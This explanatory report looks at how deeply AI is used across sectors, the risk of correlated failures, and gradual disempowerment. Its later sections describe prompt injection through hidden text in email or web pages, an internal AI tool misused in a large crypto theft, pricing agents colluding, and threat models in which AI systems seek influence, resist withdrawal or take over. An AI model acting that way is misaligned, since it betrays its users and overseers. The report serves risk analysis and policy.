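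In a Utah trial, an AI system run by the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for 191 common drugs. State and federal laws reserve this decision for clinicians, but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* bars the system from issuing new prescriptions, changing treatment or handling addictive drugs.

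Utah's medical licensing board learned of Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot only after it had started, and in April 2026 called for its immediate suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was approving every renewal before it went to a pharmacy. But that rule covers only the first of three phases. Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third.

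Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two supported renewal 97% of the time. Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases it declined to renew.

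On these figures, doctors would not support about 30 of every 1,000 renewals the AI recommends. If doctors checked 10% of renewals, about 27 of those 30 would go through unseen. Most might be harmless, since the reviewers had asked for more information and had not found a dangerous mistake. After about three months, the state's office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the renewals, and the state has begun an independent review. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, so the AI did the work but had no final authority. If Utah ended the pilot now, patients would go back to asking their doctor's office for renewals.

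### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center has used a new generation of AI weather models since June 2025. Wallace Hogsett, an officer at the centre, told the National Weather Service that the centre tested the models with partners before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters began to use the models as guidance as they gained experience during the season. The best of them, from Google DeepMind, learned from past weather, whereas conventional models calculate the weather from the laws of physics.

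DeepMind's model was already about as good as the centre's forecasters in its first season. In slides on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica that October, the weather service's parent agency, NOAA, rates the model's path forecasts as comparable to the official ones or slightly better. The official forecasts beat nearly every other model. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that, over the season, DeepMind's model also gave the best forecasts of storms' strength for most periods, with the official forecast second. The year was hard for human forecasters. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report*, count three hurricanes of the highest category in the Atlantic. According to CIRA's *New Publication*, a summary of that report, official forecasts of storms' paths beat their recent average,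 but forecasts of their strength suffered.

In 2026 DeepMind's model moved ahead of the centre's official forecasts in predicting storms' paths. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it was more accurate in both the Atlantic and the Pacific up to 6 September. In October, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would head towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model pointed from the start to the western Florida Panhandle, where the storm came ashore (Meszaros, 2026, *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*). One storm is weak evidence, but the result is consistent with the model's record earlier in the season.

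People still make the official forecast (eNCA, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, 2026). They can see the AI's prediction first, so a forecaster who had simply copied its tracks would probably have been more accurate on average up to early September. There is still reason to keep the forecaster, because the model that is best on average can be badly wrong about a particular storm, and someone has to explain to a mayor why a town should evacuate.

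If Google withdrew its model, forecasters would still have conventional models and an AI system run by NOAA. They would lose some accuracy, which could matter a lot to a town in the path of a storm like Isaias, but they could still issue warnings. That fallback depends on governments still paying for conventional models after AI models have become more accurate.

### Finance

Banks let software make many small decisions. When someone taps a card in a shop, the bank's fraud-detection system has a fraction of a second to approve or block the payment, so no employee can review it first. If the system makes a mistake, the customer is usually a little embarrassed and has to make a phone call.

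The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervise British finance, surveyed nearly 120 firms in 2024, and three quarters were using AI. Of the uses they reported, 55% involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Firms rated 62% of the uses as having low importance to their business. Almost half said they only partly understood the AI they used, often because another company had built it. The survey came before AI agents were common, so firms may have delegated more to AI since.

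If a bank lost its AI, the effect would depend on which system failed. The bank could screen payments with fixed rules for a while, accepting more fraud and false alarms. Losing a supplier that many banks share would be harder to manage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the world's largest economies, warned in 2024 about the sector's reliance on a small number of AI suppliers. Since January 2025, European Union law has required financial firms to plan how they would leave a technology supplier that supports their critical functions. Banks also need people who can carry out these plans.

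### Electricity and water

Utilities use AI mainly to inform people. It forecasts how much electricity customers will need and how much wind and solar farms will produce, helps schedule repairs, and answers customers' questions. A bad forecast can be expensive, but an engineer has a chance to notice it before anyone changes how a power station is running.

Utilities automated much of the control of physical equipment long ago. Protective relays, for instance, disconnect a faulty power line far faster than a person could. But most of these devices follow fixed rules that engineers can test, and a model that has learned its behaviour from data is much harder to test. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and partner agencies in several countries published advice on using AI in such control systems. They told operators to keep people responsible for safety, to make sure that equipment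 can keep running safely if the AI fails, and not to let language models make safety decisions. The advice does not show how many utilities follow it.

Utilities have sometimes had to manage without their control software. In 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and crews restored it within hours by operating the switches by hand at the substations. In 2023 hackers took over a controller at a water pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the staff ran the station manually. Neither system was an AI, but manual operation would also work if an AI system failed, as long as the utility still employed enough people who knew the equipment.

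### Driverless taxis

Road transport has gone further than any of these sectors in letting AI act alone, but only in very few vehicles. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, gave about 15 million rides in 2025 with nobody in the driver's seat. By September of that year, its cars had driven a total of about 127 million miles without a driver, less than 0.01 per cent of the distance Americans drive in a year.

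Waymo calculates that over those miles its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had in the same places. The company did the analysis itself, but the difference is too large to dismiss easily. The evidence on deaths alone is much weaker, because fatal accidents are rare. American drivers have a little over one per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have had only one or two over that distance. The cars also make mistakes that most drivers wouldn't. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

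Waymo's cars drive without a person approving each move, but they can send requests for help to remote staff in confusing situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out many of the city's traffic lights, and the cars sent so many confirmation requests at once that the staff couldn't keep up. Some cars stood still and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service.

A city can still manage without driverless taxis. Cruise, a rival of Waymo's, stopped all its driverless operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian and California suspended its permits. Passengers could take another taxi, a bus or their own car. They would have fewer choices in a city where most taxi drivers had quit.

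### Armed forces

Official sources show that military use of AI is broad, but not how heavily militaries rely on it. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial chatbots to its roughly three million staff. NATO announced earlier that year that it had bought a version of the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to help commanders interpret battlefield data. The Pentagon's staff may not all use the chatbots, and neither announcement gives AI authority to use force.

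The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That is looser than requiring a person to approve each shot. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since about 1980, can detect, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself, because a crew may have only seconds to react. Like a protective relay, it has life-and-death authority without modern AI.

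There is little official evidence on what would happen if a military unit lost its AI. When the US Air Force let AI fly a modified F-16 in practice dogfights in 2023, safety pilots sat on board, ready to switch it off, but never had to. The pilots were a good fallback for an experiment, but the tests don't show whether a headquarters that had planned with AI for months could go back to maps and radios.

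### Does high-stakes use still lag?

Comparing breadth, authority and fallback side by side makes the differences between the sectors clearer. The ratings are judgements, and those for finance, utilities and the military are based on thinner evidence than the others.

| Sector | Breadth | Delegated authority | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | High in large hospitals, lower in small ones | Low: AI sorts and warns, clinicians decide | Good while staffing stays the same |
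| Weather warning | High in hurricane forecasting | Low: forecasters issue the forecast | Good while conventional models keep running |
| Finance | High | High for small, fast decisions, otherwise low | Mixed: weaker where firms share a supplier |
| Electricity and water | Moderate in offices, apparently low in control systems | Low for AI, high for older automation | Good where crews can work equipment by hand |
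| Road transport | Very low for driverless cars | Very high in those cars | Good while other transport remains |
| Armed forces | High for access to chatbots, unclear in combat | Unclear for AI, high for some older weapons | Largely unknown |

Narayanan and Kapoor's claim still holds for how much authority AI has, with driverless taxis as the main exception, but it doesn't hold well for how widely AI is used. Large hospitals and banks adopted AI earlier than most businesses, and the hurricane centre went from testing a new kind of model to relying on its guidance within one season.

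The speed of feedback probably explains some of the difference. A hurricane forecast can be checked within five days, and the centre scores every one, so forecasters could soon see that they could trust the new model. The Swedish researchers enrolled their last patient in December 2022 and had to wait two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. When feedback is this slow, careful institutions will take years to adopt a tool, and a careless one can adopt a bad tool without finding out, as happened with sepsis.

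AI could also gain more authority without better models, as it would in Utah if Doctronic stopped showing nine out of ten decisions to a doctor.

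## How does wide use change accidents and attacks?

Many AI users rely on the same few models, so one fault can reach all of them on the same day. This is a common-mode failure, in which a fault in a shared component makes many systems fail at once. Scaling up an accident rate, for example from one accident a year among a thousand users to a thousand among a million, assumes that each user's software fails for its own reasons.

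Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance that their AI system fails on a given day. If each hospital has a separate system and the failures are independent, at least one hospital has a failure on about 63% of days, but ten or more fail on the same day only about once in 36,000 years. If all 100 hospitals share one system, no hospital has a failure on 99% of days, but all 100 fail on the other 1%, which is three or four days a year.

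The expected number of failures is one a day in both cases, but patients are worse off when every hospital's system fails at once. Ambulances can take patients to the next hospital when one system fails, but when they all fail there is nowhere to send them, and each hospital has only its own fallback. A regulator who counted only failures per hospital would miss this difference.

Most real cases fall between these two extremes. How close they come to the second depends on how alike the AI systems are, and products from different companies can be more alike than they look.

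### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same variety of a crop can lose the whole harvest to one disease. By analogy, computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this can do harm even if nothing breaks. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

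Suppose two firms each hire one of the same three candidates, who are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and an algorithm does so 59% of the time. In a standard model of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But if both use it, their two hires are together worth 12.33 on average, compared with 12.41 if both use human evaluators. When the algorithm wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both firms miss that person, whereas a second human evaluator would rank the candidates independently and might not make the same mistake.

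The loss in this example is under 1%. Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that firms that choose for themselves lose at most half the value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. The proof assumes that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. The guarantee weakens gradually as the advice departs from that assumption, and it disappears only if there is no limit on how biased the advice can be.

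Both results concern the firms, while *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) studied the people they judge. It divided the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected by chance. If two employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, chance alone would lead both to reject the same 1%. If both reject the same 5%, the score is 5. Systems trained on the same data reliably scored higher. Systems built on the same underlying model gave mixed results, depending on how developers had adapted it, so a shared component doesn't always lead to shared failures.

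Later studies found that using models from different companies mostly doesn't solve the problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

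*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found much the same in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean that they always rose and fell together. If the errors were equal in size and had a correlation of 0.78, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by about 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent. A bank that consults three AI models therefore gets much less independent checking than it might expect.

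When language models make similar errors, some job applicants can be shut out entirely. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for similar jobs. If the firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When the firms ranked applicants with a variety of language models, about 20% got none, though some of those people may have been unsuitable. When the simulated firms could keep making offers until they had filled their jobs, they did best with the latest models, despite the similar errors. Successful applicants also got jobs they liked more when all the firms used a single model, because they had more offers to choose from.

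*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) traced some of the similarity to post-training, the stage at which developers turn a raw language model into a useful assistant. It compared ten models before and after this stage, and found that the share of applicants rejected by all ten rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Part of this is good news, since post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, and competent judges should often agree. But it also made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants, with the shift appearing in eight of the ten. Someone turned away by one prejudiced manager can try another firm, but that helps much less if the next firm's software has the same bias.

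### The Flash Crash and the CrowdStrike outage

Two failures of ordinary software show what happens when many systems go wrong together. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Much of the fall happened within minutes, and prices recovered most of the loss within half an hour.

US regulators traced the start of the Flash Crash to one investment firm's program, which was selling futures contracts worth $4.1 billion. The program set its selling speed by trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders' programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. Then an automatic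 safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

After the Flash Crash, regulators introduced limits that block trades in a share too far from its recent price. They also tightened the circuit breaker for the whole market, which now halts trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%. The old rule required a 10% fall in the Dow, a narrower index, and the Flash Crash never reached that threshold. The new rule halted trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. Regulators also made brokers check their customers' automated orders before sending them to an exchange.

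The second failure began with software that protects computers from hackers. On 19 July 2024, its maker, CrowdStrike, sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start properly, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights. Researchers later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they examined.

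Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit less than 1% of all Windows computers. The harm was so great because CrowdStrike's customers include many airlines, hospitals and banks. A product used in only a small part of the economy can therefore still cause widespread harm if it is common among the organisations everyone else relies on.

CrowdStrike now sends such updates out in stages, starting with its own computers, and lets customers delay them. Microsoft began changing Windows so that security products can run outside the core of the operating system, which makes a fault in them less likely to crash the whole machine.

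A bad update to an AI model might be harder to catch than one that visibly crashes computers. A model that has become slightly worse at choosing drug doses will still give confident answers. Each hospital using it might see only one or two odd cases and never learn that other hospitals had seen them too.

### AI and financial stability

Financial authorities worry about common-mode failures because banks and traders already tend to act together. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) advise the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the European Union's financial system. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, they checked 11 features of today's AI against five sources of financial crises, such as borrowing too much or relying on a firm that nobody can replace. They judged that the difficulty of monitoring AI makes all five worse, and that the similarity of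 models and the small number of suppliers each make four worse. They didn't estimate the size of these effects.

A falling market is a clear example of the danger from similar models. If many banks' models rate the same bonds as risky after the same news, the banks all try to sell at once. The price falls, which leads the models to rate the bonds as even riskier, and the banks sell more. In a more varied group of investors, some would think the bonds were now cheap, and their buying would slow the fall.

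Herding is much older than AI, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge. Risk managers learn from the same textbooks, and four suppliers of risk-management software have more than half the market. So AI would make existing habits worse and speed them up. Flash crashes have done limited damage so far because prices recovered quickly and few institutions were involved, but AI could bring the same speed to other parts of finance.

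Speed could matter a great deal for bank deposits. A bank lends out most of the money it takes in, so it can't repay all its customers at once. It survives partly because most customers are slow to move their money. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, warned in November 2026 that AI agents could move deposits faster than banks can respond, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Even without AI agents, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023.

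It is less clear how much financial experts worry about herding. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that 87% of the contacts the Federal Reserve surveyed named AI as an important risk to the financial system. But their worries included cyberattacks and two things that would be dangerous even if no bank used AI: the way AI companies are borrowing, and a fall in share prices if AI earnings disappoint.

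Firms can also share a weakness without using AI for the same thing. One bank may use AI to score loans while another uses it to detect fraud, but if both systems rely on the same cloud company, both stop working when it fails. A European Central Bank paper makes this point and calls for stronger oversight of critical suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). Cecchetti and colleagues note that even an AI failure in a power grid or telephone network could stop digital payments and so cause a financial crisis.

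Their proposals include better circuit breakers and new rules on how much capital and ready cash banks must hold. Circuit breakers suit stock exchanges, where a pause gives people time to notice that a price makes no sense, better than they suit bank deposits, where suspending withdrawals may convince customers that they were right to panic.

### Agents that react to one another

In 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered the same textbook about flies, and each let a program set the price. One program charged 0.9983 times the other seller's price, to be slightly cheaper. The other charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price, perhaps because its owner planned to buy the book from the first seller if anyone ordered it. Each rule made sense alone, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round. At that rate, a $100 book passes $1 million after 39 rounds. The textbook's price reached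 $23.7 million before someone noticed.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, sorts failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when the agents want the same thing. Two driverless cars might meet head-on in a narrow street, one programmed to swerve left and the other right, so that both end up on the same side. Each would have passed every test with cars of its own make. Conflict arises when agents have competing aims, for example if two companies' purchasing agents keep outbidding each other for scarce medicines. In collusion, agents cooperate against people's interests, as when sellers' pricing agents learn to keep prices high without being told to. Economists have produced this pricing behaviour in experiments with language models.

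Bank runs are another failure that takes more than one agent, because withdrawing money is only disastrous if others do it too. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues simulated how two kinds of AI behave in such situations. Programs that learned by trial and error coordinated well but were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but they behaved unpredictably and differently from one another. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the herding worry, since widely used language models need not all withdraw at once. But regulators would still have to plan for behaviour that is hard to predict.

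Wide use makes these failures more likely because it increases the number of possible encounters between agents. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, and a thousand can form 499,500. A developer can test an agent on its own and perhaps against a few common rivals, but nobody can test every combination that will occur in a real market.

### AI tools as targets

The hospital example assumes a fixed 1% chance of failure. This is reasonable for accidents, but attackers choose their targets. Suppose it costs $1 million to find a way into an AI product, and each firm that uses the product has $50,000 worth stealing. The attack would lose money if only one firm used the product, but it could bring in $5 million if 100 firms did. Wide use therefore increases both the damage from a successful attack and the chance that someone will attempt one.

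An AI tool with access to accounts is a particularly attractive target. Employees give it permission to read their email, search company files or run programs, because it isn't much use otherwise. Whoever gains control of the tool gains those permissions too. The attacker may not need to steal a password, because a language model takes instructions in ordinary text and can't always distinguish its user's instructions from ones a stranger has hidden in an email or a web page.

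An internal AI tool played a part in what may be the largest financial theft ever. In October 2026, North Korean hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the operation began in June. The hackers used a fake job interview and software hidden in an advertisement to get into two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used one of Binance's own AI tools to help reach two more engineers' machines. They finally drained the money through a third engineer's computer.

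Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told the newspaper that only the tool was new. The rest was familiar tricks, such as a malicious file, reused passwords and an overly broad permission. "None of it required a model," Segal said. Segal argues that people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have hardly asked what hackers can do with their victims' AI.

Segal's argument is persuasive, even though Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity during video calls. It is less certain that the tool made the theft possible. The hackers were already inside, and an ordinary administrative program with the same access might have served them just as well, so the tool's access seems to have mattered more than its intelligence. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance has since rebuilt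 systems and withdrawn the affected engineers' credentials.

Bengio and colleagues cite analyses by AI companies showing that criminals and groups linked to governments also use AI to help carry out cyberattacks. That danger would remain even if Binance and every other company stopped using AI, whereas the danger Segal describes grows with each tool a company connects to its systems.

Personal agents create a similar problem for banks. A bank could treat almost any automated login as suspicious when few customers used agents, but it can't do so if millions of customers let agents pay their bills. Barr also noted that banks may be unable to confirm that a customer has authorised an agent to act in an account.

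### How to stop systems failing together

Wide use also helps defenders. In 2025 the US military research agency DARPA held the final of a contest in which AI systems looked for security flaws in widely used open-source software. The systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. Sharing a program exposes many organisations to the same flaw, but it also means that one repair can protect them all. Banks already use AI to detect suspicious payments, and a system with access to many banks' transactions may detect fraud that no single bank could.

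People make mistakes too, and a shared AI system may fail much less often than the people or software it replaces. Whether having fewer failures makes up for their happening together depends on how many the rest of society can absorb at once. Suppose neighbouring hospitals can take the patients of up to ten hospitals whose AI has failed. The last column of the table counts the failed hospitals beyond those ten.

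| Arrangement for 100 hospitals | Average failures a day | Chance that more than ten fail on one day | Average failed hospitals a day without cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate systems | 1 | About 1 in 160 million | Practically 0 |
| One shared system | 1 | 1% | 0.90 |
| One shared system, ten times as reliable | 0.1 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Ten suppliers with ten hospitals each | 1 | 0.43% | 0.04 |

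Ten suppliers of ordinary quality leave fewer hospitals without cover at once than one supplier whose system is ten times as reliable, even though they fail ten times as often. If harm depended only on the number of failures, the reliable shared system would be the better choice. Waymo's driverless taxis involve the same trade-off. They seem to have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but when San Francisco's traffic lights went out, the taxis had to ask the same office for help.

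The advantage of ten suppliers depends on their systems failing independently, and the research on correlated errors gives reason to doubt that they would. If a tenth of each system's failures came from a fault that hit all ten suppliers at once, the figure in the last column would rise from 0.04 to about 0.13, which is worse than the single reliable system. Ten products built on one company's model, or running in one company's data centres, could easily share a tenth of their failures. A hospital regulator would need to know both who sells each product and what it is built on.

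Releasing updates in stages is probably the cheapest protection. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial on a few thousand machines would very likely have exposed the fault before the update reached millions. Staging works less well for faults that take months to show, and it doesn't protect against a power failure at a data centre. It also has a drawback when the update repairs a security flaw, because customers who get the update last stay exposed while attackers study the repair to find the flaw.

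## Could people lose the ability to steer or withdraw AI?

Accidents and attacks give people reasons to change how they use AI. Even without accidents or attacks, wide use could be dangerous if it slowly took away people's power to make such changes.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee what it will do. By the time they know its effects, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma. One of his examples was the car. Early in the 20th century, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads. By the time its larger effects were clear, people had built homes, shops and factories in places they could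 hardly reach without a car.

Collingridge advised relying less on forecasts and preferring technologies that people can correct easily after a mistake. For AI, ease of correction depends mostly on having a workable fallback. A hospital that uses AI everywhere can still withdraw it if staff could manage without it.

### The gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, the state and culture even if AI improved only in small steps and no AI system ever tried to seize power. Their argument has six steps:

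1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they can't run without people's work and thought.
3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where these systems already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
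5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people end up unable to command resources or influence events.

The economy is the easiest case to follow. In the United States, pay for work has been about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. Firms make what people want because people have money to spend, and most of them earn it by doing work that firms need. If firms needed AI instead of workers, the money would go to whoever owned or controlled the AI, and firms would start making what those customers wanted.

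Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A ruler who mistreats too many of them loses revenue, and troops may refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded mainly by oil, which have less need to tax their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. AI could also reduce governments' need to tax their citizens, while taking over much of the work of the police and army.

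Their account of culture is more speculative. They describe ideas as competing with one another and depending on people to hold and spread them, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. That limit on harmful ideologies would weaken if AI systems wrote, spread and acted on most ideas.

When one part of society fails people, relying on another part to compensate can leave them more dependent on it. Suppose AI took most jobs, and the government taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income. People might live comfortably, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because fixing the economic problem this way makes people's welfare depend on the state remaining benevolent. Companies that profit from replacing workers would also have the money and the motive to lobby that state.

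They describe a milder outcome in which people get richer while their share of influence shrinks. In a worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

Dependence alone is not enough for either outcome. A city depends completely on its water supply, but its voters can still replace the people who run it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. Evidence that people rely on AI therefore supports only part of the argument.

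### Christiano, Kasirzadeh and Bales

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is an influential forerunner. In its first half, AI makes society much better at achieving whatever can be measured. A police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, which it could do by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. As AI gets better at meeting such targets, the targets drift further from what people actually want. In the second half, training produces AI systems that try to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

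In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano imagined a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI employees, and gave two reasons why people couldn't go back. They would have no other way of getting the work done, and the AI systems would be powerful enough to stop them. The first obstacle could arise from dependence alone, while the second would arise only if the AI systems resisted.

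In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a powerful AI causes one abrupt catastrophe, with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms, such as misinformation and lost privacy, wear down society's resilience. Eventually a shock, which need not involve AI, causes a collapse that society can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

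*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) also starts from many harms but concentrates on how they make one another worse. A government busy responding to AI-assisted cyberattacks has less capacity to deal with unemployment, much as Covid left British hospitals with little room for other patients. Rich people may not notice the damage, because they can pay for private hospitals and guarded homes. Bales describes three ways this could lead to catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, most decisions gradually passing to AI, and a takeover by AI systems that a weakened society fails to stop. Bales argues only that this is plausible enough to investigate.

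The last column of the table is a judgement about how much it would help if every AI system did exactly what its owner intended.

| Account | How people lose control | How it ends | Would obedient AI prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Lasting loss of influence, perhaps of necessities | No |
| Christiano | AI pursues poor targets, then its own influence | Slow drift, then sudden breakdown | The breakdown, mostly; the drift, only in part |
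| Kasirzadeh | Smaller harms wear down resilience | A shock causes collapse | Only in part |
| Bales | Harms worsen one another and overload society | Concentrated power, drift or takeover | The takeover, mostly; the rest, only in part |

The accounts therefore call for different precautions. Better training of AI systems would help a great deal against Christiano's breakdown, but Kulveit and colleagues say it would not be enough against theirs, because society as a whole could drift even if each system followed its instructions perfectly. Gradual disempowerment does not require AI to dominate people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) summarises an earlier paper by Bales that distinguishes such domination from AI leaving people incapable or without a say.

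### Do people lose their skills?

If people forget how to do the work AI does for them, they will find it harder to withdraw AI and to notice its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 very experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen but was switched on only on certain days. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

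Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its true size could be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less focused when they work without it.

Other details make that explanation less certain. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the number of examinations nearly doubled between the two periods because Poland had suspended a screening programme, which freed up appointments. The doctors may have been more hurried, or their patients different. In the second period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients even with AI's help, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Their skills could have declined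 too far for AI to make up the difference, but something else could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing what happens when a hospital withdraws AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

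| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before getting it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower, with an uncertainty range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The best estimate from Poland was a 31% fall. The Norwegian result counts against a lasting loss of that size, though the two studies counted different growths. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone.

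That would make AI easier to withdraw, but it wouldn't protect a hospital whose AI fails for a single afternoon. Three of the less experienced Norwegian doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so their results are weak evidence. Everyone in both studies had learned the job without AI, so neither study can show how well a doctor who had used it since the first day of training would cope without it.

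*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, classes the Polish finding as a signal that needs confirmation. Evidence from other kinds of work points more consistently to harm to skills, although it mostly concerns people who never learned the skill in question. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a later quiz on the task, compared with 67% for the others, and did especially badly at finding errors in code, a skill people need to check what AI has written.

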